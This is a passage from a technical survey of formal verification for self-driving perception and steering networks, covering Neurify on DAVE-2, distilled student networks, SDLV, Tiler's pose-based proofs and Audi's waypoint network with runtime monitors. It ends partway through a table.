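In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) tried to bound the steering output of a smaller relative of DAVE-2 under small changes to every pixel. Their network had 10,276 ReLUs and two convolutional layers instead of five. It was trained on 101,396 images from public driving recordings released by the online school Udacity. Their verifier, Neurify, bounds each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, as Fast-Lin does. It then splits the neurons with the most influence on the output into separate cases and passes those cases to a linear solver.

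The specification let the steering move by up to 30 degrees from the network's own output on the original photograph. Wang and colleagues picked ten photographs at random and gave Neurify an hour for each problem:

| Change allowed in each pixel value | Proved | Violated | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| ±2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| ±5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| ±8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| ±10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

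Some of the properties whose checks timed out may still hold, but the violations are definite. For two of the ten photographs, changing pixel values by at most 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, too little for anyone to notice, moved the steering by 30 degrees or more.

The network was far more robust when all the pixels changed by the same amount. For uniform brightness changes of up to ten steps, Neurify proved the property on all ten photographs, whereas changing each pixel independently by up to ten steps had produced violations on all ten. Violations became common only at much larger brightness changes. At 100 steps, Neurify proved the property in one case and found violations in seven.

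Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, found the same weakness without a verifier. They searched for harmful changes to Udacity images and raised a steering network's mean squared error by a factor of 69 in the worst case. So when a verifier cannot prove that an ordinary steering network is stable, the network may actually be unstable.

### Ten properties of the full-size network

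Shriver, Xu, Elbaum and Dwyer studied the full-size design in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019). NVIDIA had not released its trained weights, so they used a copy that another group had trained on the Udacity recordings. It had 82,669 neurons, 55,296 of them in the first convolutional layer.

They wrote ten properties, each for a randomly chosen test photograph. Each property required the steering to stay within ten degrees of the label, the recorded steering-wheel angle, when every pixel value could change by up to two. The ten-degree limit is a third of the 2018 tolerance. Because the label does not depend on the network, they could check the same ten properties on any steering network.

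Neurify could not prove or disprove any of the ten properties for the original network. It returned "unknown" every time, after an average of 20,318 seconds (more than five and a half hours) per property and nearly eleven hours on the slowest one. Some runs crashed, so these figures are the best of up to five tries. Shriver and colleagues attribute the failure to loose bounds over so large a network. Some of the properties may well be false, given the two violations on the smaller network at a looser tolerance.

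### Removing layers and training a student

Their remedy was to change the network. A developer names the layers to remove, and a program called R4V deletes them, resizes the neighbouring layers to fit, and trains the resulting network by distillation. R4V runs the same image through the original network, called the teacher, and the smaller one, called the student, then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the squared difference between their outputs. For a steering network, this training doesn't directly use the recorded human steering angles. Training took about 11 hours per student.

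Shriver and colleagues wanted a student whose mean squared difference from the teacher was below 0.01 and for which Neurify could settle every property in under three hours. Three of the 16 students met both criteria. Udacity recorded steering in radians, and the errors are probably on the same scale, in which case a mean squared difference of 0.01 means a typical gap of 5.7 degrees. The table converts the other figures in the same way.

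| Layers removed | Neurons | Mean squared difference | Typical gap | Ten properties | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the teacher) | 82,669 | 0 | 0° | all unknown | 20,318 s |
| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 3.1° | all proved | under 3 hours |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 4.1° | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timeout | under 3 hours |
| Three convolutional | 74,045 | 0.008 | 5.1° | all settled | about 5,000 s |
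| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 5.1° | all proved | under 3 hours |
| All but one | 11 | 0.062 | 14.3° | all proved | seconds |

(For the student with 74,045 neurons, the paper also gives a speed-up of 6.3 times, which would put the average nearer 3,200 seconds.)

The two fully connected layers in the second row hold only 1,264 neurons, about 1.5% of the total, but removing them allowed ten previously unknown properties to be proved. Removing two convolutional layers eliminated nearly four times as many neurons but settled only six properties, so neuron count is a poor guide to difficulty here. Each neuron in the larger fully connected layer sums all 1,600 outputs of the last convolution and accumulates the looseness in their bounds, which may be why that layer made verification so much harder. But each student also has newly trained weights, so the improvement can't be attributed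 entirely to the missing layers.

Another student network kept two convolutional layers and two of the fully connected ones, in the same sequence as the 2018 network. Neurify proved all ten properties on it, taking 2,449 seconds each on average. This is odd because the 2018 network had yielded only one proof in ten under the same pixel change, even with a tolerance three times as wide. The photographs and weights were different, and a student trained to copy a teacher may be smoother than a network trained on human steering, but neither paper tests that explanation.

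The quickest proofs were the least useful. Reluplex could not handle convolutions, so Shriver and colleagues removed all five convolutional layers. Reluplex then proved every property in under a minute, on a student whose error was 0.062. The 11-neuron student and a third student with 161 neurons had the same error. The most likely reason is that all three return roughly the teacher's average output whatever the image, which would give an error equal to the variance of the teacher's outputs. If so, these proofs concern networks whose output barely depends on the image, and the ten labelled angles must lie close together, since one nearly constant output was within ten degrees of them all.

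### Why the proof stays with the student

Write f for the teacher and g for the student. A proof about g would carry over to f if somebody could show that the two never differ by more than some amount η, for any image x in the box. Then:

|f(x) − label| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − label| ≤ η + 10°

The measured error cannot be used as η because it is an average over photographs in a dataset, and almost all images in the box do not appear in any dataset. Even on photographs, the average can be small when a few differences are large. A student that was 30 degrees off on one image in a hundred, and perfect on the rest, would have a mean squared difference of 0.0027, lower than that of any student in the table. To prove a value for η, a verifier would have to analyze both networks together, including the 82,669 neurons that Neurify could not handle.

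The proofs therefore hold only for the student network, and they are useful only if the car uses that network. Shriver and colleagues intend the student to be deployed, and they state that refactoring does not guarantee that the two networks behave alike. Ghalan and colleagues take the same approach in 2026, with distilled students that drive in a simulator.

A developer who deploys the student also can't rely much on DAVE-2's driving record on New Jersey roads, because the student has three fewer layers than DAVE-2 and different weights. In the 2019 study, the students were evaluated by their error on recorded images and were not tested at steering a car.

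### SDLV: a search that finds nothing

Wu, Lv and colleagues (2021) present SDLV as the first tool to verify steering-angle safety automatically, although Neurify had proved steering properties three years earlier. SDLV extends DLV, which looks for small changes that make an image classifier switch its answer. A steering network has no classes, so Wu and colleagues had to define when an altered image counts as having the "same class" as the original.

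An altered image must meet three conditions. Its steering output must differ from the label by no more than a multiple of the network's usual error. The difference must also stay within a fixed number of degrees, five in the main experiment. Finally, the image must activate exactly the same proportion of neurons as the original did. This last condition is there because that proportion correlates with the steering angle, but the correlation was only −0.25 over 3,000 images. A change could therefore fail the condition without harming the steering. That may be why one of the reported counterexamples moved the steering only from 2.57 to 0.23 degrees, even though the paper treats changes above six degrees as the dangerous ones.

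The search begins in the network's first hidden layer, which has 1,824 dimensions by the paper's count. SDLV selects at most 50, 150 or 300 of them, raises or lowers their values in a fixed order, and maps the result back to an image. With these limits, it found counterexamples for 37, 52 and 73 of 100 photographs, taking 5 to 25 minutes each. A counterexample counted only if all three experts who examined it agreed.

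SDLV reports a photograph as safe if the search ends without a counterexample. The theory behind DLV also requires the search to cover the whole region, in steps small enough that no wrong decision is missed between neighbouring points. The experiments fall far short of this. If each of 300 values can rise, fall or stay the same, there are 3 to the power 300 combinations, a number with 144 digits, and a single pass in a fixed order visits hardly any of them. At least 21 of the photographs reported safe after a search over 150 dimensions failed when SDLV could use 300, which still left 1,524 dimensions unsearched.

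SDLV, as Wu and colleagues ran it, is not sound. It computes no bound on the steering, and its "safe" result means only that a limited search found no counterexample. The counterexamples are more valuable, because anyone can check one by running the network on that image. *Verification of Steering Angle Safety for Self-Driving Cars Using Convex Optimization*, a later paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, judges the steering with a method from trajectory planning, which is a more natural test than counting active neurons. It still uses the DLV search, so it has the same limits.

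### Guarantees with a probability attached

Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also study changes too small to see. They present a framework for finding weaknesses in driving networks and giving probabilistic guarantees based on statistical analysis. Such a guarantee limits the probability of a violation, whereas a verified bound rules one out.

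The difference is large when there are thousands of pixels. If a tester draws 3,000 random variants of a photograph from a pixel box and the steering stays in range on every one, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one random variant in a thousand would push the steering out of range. This is useful if the concern is sensor noise and the draws resemble that noise.

Random sampling, however, reveals almost nothing about the worst image in the box. In a simplified example, the output depends on 30,000 brightness values, each with a weight of the same size w. If every value moves up or down by two at random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically shifts by 2w times the square root of 30,000, or about 346w. If every value instead moves by two in the direction that pushes the steering to the left, the output shifts by 60,000w, about 173 times as far. Random sampling will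 in practice never produce that second pattern, but an attacker who follows the network's gradient finds it at once, and a sound verifier has to allow for it.

### Attempts since 2019

Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the ten properties for the 82,669-neuron network itself. In *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020) built the refactoring tool into a generator of test problems for verifiers. The generator can start from a network that is too hard to verify and scale it down. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) objects that retraining and distilling networks takes a lot of computing time and often produces problems whose correct answer is unknown.

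A much smaller project gives some idea of how awkward the tools were for steering-like outputs. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari and colleagues at Maynooth University in Ireland trained a network to return the coordinates of the centre of a track, using 385 pictures from a toy-sized robot on Lego road plates. Their property required both coordinates to stay within 0.1 of their original values when each pixel value changed by up to 48 out of 255.

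ERAN returned "unknown" after five seconds. Reluplex and BaB could not process the network because it contained operations they did not support, and a fourth tool stopped with an error. The group found α,β-CROWN unsuitable, at least without modification, for a network that outputs numbers instead of classes. A MATLAB toolbox computed output bounds, which the group took as a sign of how sensitive the network was to changes in the image. The pixel changes were 24 times as large as those in the DAVE-2 properties, so the property may well have been false.

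Failures like these become outdated quickly, and the leading verifiers of 2026 are far more capable than Neurify was. Rerunning the ten properties on these newer tools would take little effort and be informative. Driving researchers have put their effort elsewhere. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from August 2026, describes the formal verification of end-to-end driving networks as much less developed than benchmark testing.

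### Ten degrees on a real road

Even if a modern verifier proved all ten properties for the full network, a car maker would not learn much, because each one permits such a wide range of steering outputs.

On a car like the Nissan Leaf, ten degrees at the steering wheel means 0.58 degrees at the front wheels. By the bicycle model, with the same wheelbase and lane margin as before, a constant error of that size takes a centred car out of its lane in about two thirds of a second at 30 m/s (67 mph). To stay in the lane at that speed, a one-second error would have to be below about 4.4 degrees at the steering wheel, and a two-second error below 1.1 degrees. At 20 mph, the car takes 2.2 seconds to leave its lane with a ten-degree error, so the specification is less unreasonable in town. At 30 m/s, the 30 degrees of the 2018 experiment would require a sideways acceleration of about 9 m/s², roughly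 the most that ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road.

An error may not last that long, because DAVE-2 receives 30 images a second and the next output may be better. But each property covers a single photograph, and ten photographs are only as many as the network receives in a third of a second. The ten properties do not rule out errors to the same side on twenty frames in a row.

The label is also a poor reference point, because it records what one driver did at one moment. If the driver was drifting when the camera took the picture, the property requires the network's output to be within ten degrees of the drifting driver's steering angle. The Udacity recordings also include pictures from cameras on the left and right of the car, labelled with the same wheel position as the centre picture. A picture from the left camera looks like the view from a car further to the left, which should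 steer more to the right than the label indicates. NVIDIA had corrected for this in its own training data. On the same assumption about units, the teacher's typical error against its labels is about five degrees, which is half the tolerance, even when no pixels are changed.

A steering property can be stated without labels that give the correct angle for each image. The documentation of DNNV, a program that translates one property for many verifiers, gives an example in *Property Reduction*. The example is for DroNet, a network that steers a drone and estimates the probability of a collision. For every possible image, if that probability is at most 0.1, the steering must stay within five degrees of straight ahead. For a car, a rule like this would forbid the steering needed on an empty but sharp bend. Because the rule covers all possible images, an image of pure static could also be a counterexample.

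The DAVE-2 properties also omit the car's lateral offset and heading error, which a tighter tolerance would not fix. Nobody can calculate from a photograph and a labelled angle whether the permitted steering would bring the car back to the centre of its lane or carry it across the line. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still steer a few degrees further left when the car is 60 cm left of centre, provided that the human driver's angle at that moment was within ten degrees of the network's.

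## Offset and heading errors proved for every view of an idealised road

In 2019, Yang and Rinard started from the car's position instead of a labelled photograph. They chose a range of camera poses on a simple road and calculated every image the camera could take from those poses. They proved how far a network's estimates of offset and angle could be from the true values. Their algorithm, Tiler, gives the most direct link so far between a network's output and a true sideways position. The network belongs to the split design, so it doesn't compute steering.

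### A specification that starts from the pose

The specification has three parts. A state space defines the situations in which the network has to work. An observation process maps each state to the images the camera could take there. A ground truth function gives the correct answer for each state. The state space and the observation process determine the input set, so nobody has to describe a road in pixel values.

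The scene is a straight, flat road under a black sky, with one line down the middle and one on each side. If one unit of length is about 5 cm, as Yang and Rinard suggest, the camera is 1 m above the road and each of the two lanes is 2.5 m wide. Only the camera's sideways position and its heading vary. It can be up to 40 units (2 m) to either side of the middle line and can turn up to 60 degrees either way. Each image is greyscale and measures 32 by 32 pixels.

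In this scene, offset means the distance from the middle line of the road, whereas elsewhere it means the distance from the centre of a lane. A car in the centre of the left lane therefore has an offset of 25 units. Changing the reference point adds the same constant to the estimated and true offsets, so the errors stay the same.

The network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, a fully connected layer of 100 units, and two outputs. It has about 6,200 ReLUs if each convolution exactly halves the height and width of its input, compared with more than 80,000 neurons in DAVE-2. Yang and Rinard trained it on 130,000 generated images, drawn from a slightly wider range of poses than they verified.

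### The five steps

1. Divide the state space into small rectangles, called tiles. In the main experiment, each tile covers 0.1 units of offset (5 mm) and 0.1 degrees of angle.
2. Find the range [l, u] of the true value on each tile. For offset, l and u are simply the two edges of the tile.
3. Find the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take from any pose in the tile. These ranges form a box that contains every image from the tile.
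4. Find the range [l′, u′] of the network's output on that box. Yang and Rinard used the exact MILP encoding, with one maximum and one minimum for each of the two outputs.
5. Compare the two ranges to get a bound on the error:

e = max(u′ − l, u − l′)

Suppose a tile covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 units, and the network's output on the tile's box runs from 9.4 to 11.2. The output can be too high by at most 11.2 − 10.0 = 1.2 units and too low by at most 10.1 − 9.4 = 0.7 units, so e is the larger of the two, 1.2 units.

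To see why the bound is sound, consider any pose in the state space and any image x the camera could take from it. The pose lies in some tile, so the true value y is between l and u. The image lies in that tile's box, so the output f(x) is between l′ and u′. Then f(x) − y is at most u′ − l, and y − f(x) is at most u − l′, so the error is at most e. The largest e over all tiles therefore bounds the error for every pose. If two poses produce the same image, the argument applies to each in its own tile.

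The argument requires that the tiles cover the whole state space, that each box contain every image from its tile, and that the solver's range contain every output on the box. The first and third conditions are routine to establish, but the second requires a calculation specific to the scene.

### How a tile of poses becomes a box of images

To find a pixel's brightness, Yang and Rinard follow a ray from the centre of the pixel through the camera's focal point until it meets the scene. Every ray from the upper half of the image ends in the sky, so those pixels are always 0, while every ray from the lower half lands on the road.

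Let p be the pixel's distance to the left of the image centre, q its distance below the centre and h the camera's height, with a focal length of 1. Measured to the left of the middle line, the ray lands at

s = d + (h / q)(p cos ψ + sin ψ)

The road looks the same along its whole length, so s alone determines the brightness. Moving the camera sideways moves the landing point by the same distance, and turning the camera also moves that point across the road. Over a tile, the smallest and largest values of s occur either at the corners or at an angle where the ray points straight across the road. The program therefore only has to evaluate the formula at a few poses and look up the brightnesses between those two values of s.

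One example is a pixel with p = −0.40 and q = 1.04, in a tile where d runs from 10.0 to 10.1 units and ψ from 0 to 0.1 degrees. With h = 20, the landing point s lies between 2.31 and 2.44. Brightness fades from the middle line's level to the asphalt's between 1 and 3 units from the line's centre. The pixel's value therefore lies between 105 and 112 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A pixel that shows only plain asphalt throughout the tile has just one possible value.

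Pixels near the horizon vary much more. In the first row below it, h / q is 250, so turning the camera by 0.1 degrees moves the landing point by 0.44 units. At the edge of a bright side line, such a pixel can change by almost 50 steps within one tile. A uniform box like those in the DAVE-2 properties would have to let every pixel vary by the same 50 steps, while Tiler's boxes let each pixel vary only as much as the geometry requires.

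### What the proof established

The grid has 800 steps of offset and 1,200 of angle, which makes 960,000 tiles with four MILPs each. Solving them took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or roughly 0.6 seconds of processor time per MILP.

| | Offset error | Angle error |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for every pose | at most 12.66 units (63 cm) | at most 7.13° |
| Proved for 99% of poses | at most 2.65 units (13 cm) | at most 3.69° |
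| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units (46 cm) | 4.08° |

Yang and Rinard measured the sampled errors on images they generated at steps of 0.05 within each tile. The network actually makes these errors, so its worst offset error is between 46 and 63 cm. In most of the tiles with large bounds, the network itself is inaccurate.

An error of 46 cm is surprising on a perfectly clean road whose images come from the same program as the training data. Ordinary validation would probably miss it, because at most 1% of poses can have an offset error above 13 cm, too few to change the average over the 1,000 validation images much. The proof also identifies the tiles that may contain large errors, so a developer knows where to add training images.

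Yang and Rinard give two causes for the difference between the proved and sampled errors. The first is the subtraction in step 5, which gives even a perfect network an error bound equal to the width of the tile, but this adds at most 0.1 units here. The second is the boxes, which include images that no camera pose produces, such as one where a line shifts to the left in one row and to the right in the next. Since the MILPs are exact, the boxes must account for nearly all of the remaining difference, unless the sampling missed the worst images.

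### Choosing the size of the tiles

Smaller tiles give tighter bounds, because both causes of looseness shrink with the tile. Larger tiles reduced the total time, because there were fewer of them, but only up to 0.2 units by 0.2 degrees. Beyond that size, the total time increased. Across a tile of 0.8 units by 0.8 degrees, the landing point in the first row below the horizon moves by more than 4 units, the full width of a line. A pixel there can therefore have any value from asphalt to paint. Such wide pixel ranges leave more ReLUs unstable, which makes each MILP much harder to solve.

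In a later version of the paper, Yang and Rinard let the program choose the sizes. It starts with tiles of 0.2, gives the solver five seconds per problem, and cuts any tile that fails into four. It stops at a size of 0.05. To count as verified, a tile had to have an offset error of at most 2.65 units and an angle error of at most 3.69 degrees:

| Tiles | Share of poses verified | Time |
|---|---|---|
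| Fixed at 0.4 | 13.5% | less than adaptive |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 85.2% | less than adaptive |
| Fixed at 0.05 | about 99.7% | 45.5 hours |
| Adaptive, 0.2 to 0.05 | 99.7% | 9.05 hours |

More than 80% of the state space needed no cutting. The two limits, though, are the 99% figures from the first experiment, so they describe what this network could achieve and are not based on what a car needs.

### Recognising images outside the proof

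The program keeps all its boxes, so it can check whether a new image lies in one of them. Yang and Rinard tried this on 500 ordinary images, 500 with random noise on every pixel and 500 of a wider road with a double middle line. The check accepted all the ordinary images and rejected all the others. Searching every box took 1.04 seconds per image. Searching only the tiles close to the network's estimate cut this to 0.04 seconds, which is still slightly too slow for a camera that takes 30 images a second.

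The check would also reject practically every photograph from a real road. The sky in the model is completely black, so each box requires every pixel in the upper half of the image to be exactly 0. Daylight, a tree or a distant hill would put a photograph outside the proof. A developer could use a more realistic sky, but the model would then have to include every sky the car might drive under.

### A noisy sensor

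The second case study in the later version includes measurement noise. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distance to a road sign along 32 by 32 beams, and a network classifies the sign as a square, triangle or circle. The scanner's distance and angle vary, and each measurement has Gaussian noise. Because this noise is unbounded, no finite box can contain every possible measurement, so Yang and Rinard extended each beam's range of distances by five standard deviations at both ends. The extended ranges contain all 1,024 measurements at once with a probability above 99.9%, which makes the resulting guarantee probabilistic.

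With 5,400 tiles for each shape, Tiler verified 96.9% of the state space in under five hours. Adaptive tiling verified 98.6% in about two hours, and the network was proved correct for every view of the triangle. Some of the misclassified inputs from the remaining tiles didn't look like the sign they were supposed to show, so those failures came from the boxes. Others did look like it, so the network may be fragile there.

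Yang and Rinard also tried a binarised network, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose neurons output only 0 or 1. A solver for logical formulas verified 98.3% of its state space in 35 seconds. If a developer can accept such a restricted network, verification may become hundreds of times faster.

The road images had no noise. If each pixel had noise with a standard deviation of two brightness steps, the same method would widen every pixel's range by ten steps at each end, even the many ranges that now have zero width. The ranges would then be at least as wide as the widest ones tried on the small DAVE network, where every property failed. Tiler's network is smaller and has a different task, so its results might be better, but noise would certainly loosen its bounds.

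### From position errors to a steering guarantee

Yang and Rinard did not connect their network to a steering law. As an illustration, suppose the car follows the middle line using the proportional law from earlier, with gains of 4 degrees per metre of offset and 0.5 degrees per degree of heading error:

c(d, ψ) = −(4d + 0.5ψ)

If the worst offset and angle errors occur together, the steering is wrong by at most

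4 × 0.633 + 0.5 × 7.13 = 2.53 + 3.57 = 6.1 degrees

The angle estimate contributes more than half of this, although its worst error is a smaller share of its range.

A car that is d metres to the left and parallel to the road should steer 4d degrees to the right. The network's errors could cancel up to 6.1 degrees of that, so steering in the correct direction is guaranteed only if the offset is more than about 1.5 m. The simulated car of Ghalan and colleagues has a margin of 0.668 m on either side, so it would be far outside its lane before the guarantee applied. At 20 mph, an error of 6.1 degrees at the front wheels would take that car out of its lane in about 0.7 seconds.

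The bounds for individual tiles are much more useful. With adaptive tiling, the offset error is provably at most 13 cm and the angle error at most 3.69 degrees across 99.7% of the state space. These bounds limit the steering error to 2.4 degrees (0.53 + 1.85), so a car parallel to the road is certain to steer towards the line once it is about 60 cm away, just inside the 0.668 m margin. On a tile with bounds of 1 unit and 1 degree, the steering error is at most 0.7 degrees, and the same car is certain to steer towards the line from 18 cm away.

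A developer would want to know the share of poses verified in the range where the car actually drives, because the other 0.3% could be concentrated there. The state space includes angles of up to 60 degrees, which a car keeping its lane should never reach, and a failure there would be mostly harmless. But only about 8% of the state space is within 5 degrees of straight ahead, and if all the unverified poses were in that part, they would make up 3.6% of it.

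Adding the two errors is also pessimistic, because the worst offset error and the worst angle error may occur on different images or partly cancel. A linear steering law can be attached to the network as one more layer, so that the solver bounds the steering directly, using two MILPs per tile instead of four. The correct steering varies by only 0.07 degrees within a tile, so comparing the bounds with it loses very little precision. The Stanley law in the lane-keeping system that Hsieh and colleagues study takes the same two estimates as inputs. Bounds on offset and heading would therefore bound its steering too, although the calculation is more complicated because the law isn't linear.

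### Each new dimension multiplies the tiles

Two quantities vary on the idealised road. On a real road, the curvature, light, other traffic and condition of the markings also change the image. Each must become part of the state, and Tiler must then divide that quantity's range into steps as well.

The next table assumes only 100 steps for each new quantity, far fewer than the 800 and 1,200 that Yang and Rinard used, and the same average time per tile as on the idealised road. Each row adds to the one above:

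| State | Number of tiles | Time on 40 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Offset and angle | 960,000 | 15 hours |
| + curvature | 96 million | 2 months |
| + brightness of the light | 9.6 billion | 17 years |
| + position of one other car (two quantities) | 96 trillion | 171,000 years |

Even a verifier a thousand times faster could cover only one more dimension of 100 steps in the same time, because two more would multiply the number of tiles by 10,000. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes equal time per tile, and every extra quantity that varies within a tile widens the pixel ranges.

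Worn markings are harder to cover than one extra dimension. If 20 patches of paint can each be intact or worn away, there are over a million patterns. Letting each patch have any brightness between paint and asphalt would cover them all without adding tiles, but the resulting box would also contain a road with no paint left. Images of that road look the same from every offset, so no network could estimate the offset from them, and no proof would succeed.

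Each new quantity also needs its own rule for computing pixel ranges. On a bend, for example, brightness no longer depends only on the distance s from a straight line. Yang and Rinard expect their approach to work when the state has few dimensions and the observation process can be modelled precisely. For larger state spaces, they suggest verifying selected regions.

### More realistic scenes and more dimensions

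Later researchers have replaced the three painted lines with richer scenes. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues) divides the space of camera positions into regions within which the image is identical, so one run of the network covers a whole region. It uses this to verify the paths of a simulated road-following drone. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues) instead computes an interval image, which gives a lowest and highest value for each pixel over a region of a synthetic 3D scene. This is Tiler's third step applied to general scenes, although the method lets the camera move but not turn.

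Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, compute similar bounds for scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are coloured, partly transparent blobs that software fits to photographs of a real place. Their method allows the camera to turn, handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs and runs 2 to 14 times as fast as the interval-image method. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in a second paper also called *Abstract Rendering*, pass these image bounds to neural networks. In one test, which resembles Tiler's, a camera moves along a straight line near an aeroplane or a truck, and a network has to estimate the camera's position to within 20% of the true value.

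The proofs covered between 22% and 70% of the camera positions, depending on the scene, and took from 53 minutes to six hours. Sampling found correct estimates at between 38% and 75% of the positions, so much of the shortfall comes from the network's own errors. Ji and colleagues also tested a classifier by letting the camera circle an object. In the splat scenes, they cut the circle into 62,832 pieces of about 0.006 degrees, and each run took between 15 and 19 hours. Verifying one dimension of a detailed scene therefore took about as long as verifying both dimensions of the idealised road, though on different hardware. The results also assume that the reconstructed scene matches the real place.

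Tracking how the image depends on the pose can greatly reduce the number of tiles. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) covers all six dimensions of a camera's pose with between 1,405 and 5,979 boxes, which take from 10 minutes to just under two hours to prepare. The method needs an object of known shape, such as a runway marking. It expresses the position of each of the object's corners in the image as a polynomial function of the pose, plus a bounded error. This description stays accurate over much larger boxes than independent pixel ranges do. When an image arrives, the program discards the boxes containing no pose that could have produced it and narrows the rest, in two to three seconds.

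The resulting set contained the true pose for all 100 simulated runway images and all 138 real images of a vehicle sign. For the best runway marking, the set filled an average of 0.16% of the permitted volume, but in six dimensions a set that small can still span about a third of the range in every direction. The method estimates the pose without a neural network, so its guarantees don't apply to a network that a car already uses.

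*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) does use a network, trained so that its pose error has a certified bound. The guarantee requires a flat object of known shape that is completely in view, a black-and-white image and a limit on the number of wrong pixels. It also requires any two poses that produce the same image to be close together. A traffic sign can meet these conditions, but a straight lane line looks the same from every point along the road. A lane-keeping version would therefore have to leave out the distance travelled, as Tiler does, and estimate only the offset and the angle.

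## An Audi waypoint network and a property that could not be proved

Tiler can cover every view of its idealised road because a formula gives the brightness of each pixel. Nobody has such a formula for a real motorway, so Cheng and colleagues trained a small classifier to pick out the images that a property applies to. They tried this in 2019 on a network developed by Audi and published the study at the DATE design conference in 2020.

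The Audi network takes camera images and computes the car's next waypoint, together with an orientation. It is a hot standby, running alongside a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings, ready to take over. The images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes.

Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove the direction specification, which rules out steering strongly left when the road bends strongly right. A few linear inequalities on the waypoint define steering strongly left, but the bend was much harder to define.

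### A classifier on a late layer

People can easily label photographs by whether they show a right-hand bend. Cheng and colleagues used such labels to train what they call an input property characteriser. It takes as input the neuron values that a photograph produces in one of the Audi network's last layers.

The network's remaining layers compute the waypoint from the same neurons, so the values of that layer determine both the characteriser's answer and the waypoint. A verifier can search for values that give the answer "right bend" and a waypoint far to the left. If there are none, the property holds for every image that the characteriser classifies as a right bend, because every image produces some set of values for that layer.

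Cheng and colleagues note that such networks can have millions of neurons, far more than Neurify could handle in the same year. But the verifier only has to analyse the last few layers and the characteriser, so its search involves no pixels or early layers.

### Ranges from the training data

The search will usually find a violation if the late neurons can take any values. Cheng and colleagues therefore limited the search to the range between each neuron's smallest and largest values over the training images. A verifier could instead compute limits by bound propagation from the pixels, but those limits would also include the values produced by images of pure noise.

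A small example shows how this works. Suppose the late layer has two neurons, n1 and n2, and the waypoint lies w metres to the left of straight ahead:

w = n1 − 2·n2

The characteriser returns "right bend" when n2 is at least 0.5, and a waypoint is "far left" when it is more than 1.2 m to the left. Over the training images, n1 runs from 0 to 3 and n2 from 0 to 2. These ranges allow n1 = 3 together with n2 = 0.5, which puts the waypoint 2 m to the left, so the proof fails.

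But no training image may have produced that pair of values. Suppose the difference n1 − n2 never exceeded 1.5. Then, on any right bend:

w = (n1 − n2) − n2 ≤ 1.5 − 0.5 = 1

The waypoint is at most 1 m to the left, and the property holds. The characteriser is essential, because without the condition on n2 the limit would be 1.5 m. Cheng and colleagues found that the smallest and largest values were often not enough on the Audi network either. In some cases they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

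The network's last layers contain only ReLUs and batch normalisation, which in a trained network just rescales and shifts each value. A MILP can therefore encode these layers exactly. The team used a modified version of the open-source toolkit described in *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018). Audi's highway-driving project had already used a proprietary version of the toolkit.

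### What the monitor has to do

Training images cannot show every value that the late neurons will take on the road. The proof therefore assumes that the values stay within the recorded ranges, and a monitor in the car has to check this for every image. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. The resulting theorem has two conditions:

if the late values of x are in range, and the characteriser returns "right bend" for x, then the waypoint for x is not far left

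While the monitor raises no alarm, the first condition holds, even for an image unlike any in the training data. A strange image can produce ordinary values, so the monitor may not flag it. The characteriser can also be wrong about the bend without triggering an alarm.

If the monitor fires, the proof no longer covers the current output. The waypoint may still be good, but the car needs another way to stay safe. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) suggests switching off some functions or driving more cautiously. This is awkward for a standby network, because the car may be relying on it after the main system has failed.

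False alarms are a practical problem. Cheng tested monitors of this general kind on a laboratory race track, where a network computed waypoints from images. The best one gave a false alarm on 0.62% of images, or one every 16 seconds on average at ten images a second. Cheng then widened the monitor to include every value that a slightly altered training image could produce, which cut the rate to 0.125%, or one every 80 seconds. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors gave no false alarms but rarely gave warnings.

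An alarm can also be a reason to extend the proof. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) drove a one-tenth-scale car round a track and widened the recorded ranges whenever an image produced values outside them. Their property had no characteriser and limited the output for all values in those ranges. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, largely because the available tools were limited.

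Repeating the whole proof after each alarm would be slow, so Cheng and Yan kept each layer's range from the original proof. If the widened inputs still produce values inside one of those ranges, the proof for the later layers remains valid. In four trials, this check took 0.16% to 5.3% as long as the original proof. Somebody still has to look at the image that caused the alarm, because widening the ranges to include an icy road would only stop the monitor from warning about ice.

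A car with this monitor could also run the characteriser and reject any far-left waypoint when the characteriser classifies the road as a right bend. This would give the same protection without a proof. The advantage of the proof is that the developer knows beforehand that the car will never have to reject a waypoint for this reason while the monitor raises no alarm.

### When the characteriser is wrong

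The basic method assumes that the characteriser is right about every training image and every other image too. Cheng and colleagues then consider what happens if it makes mistakes. Each image belongs to one of four groups, with these probabilities:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Characteriser returns "right bend" | α: covered by the proof | β: covered unnecessarily |
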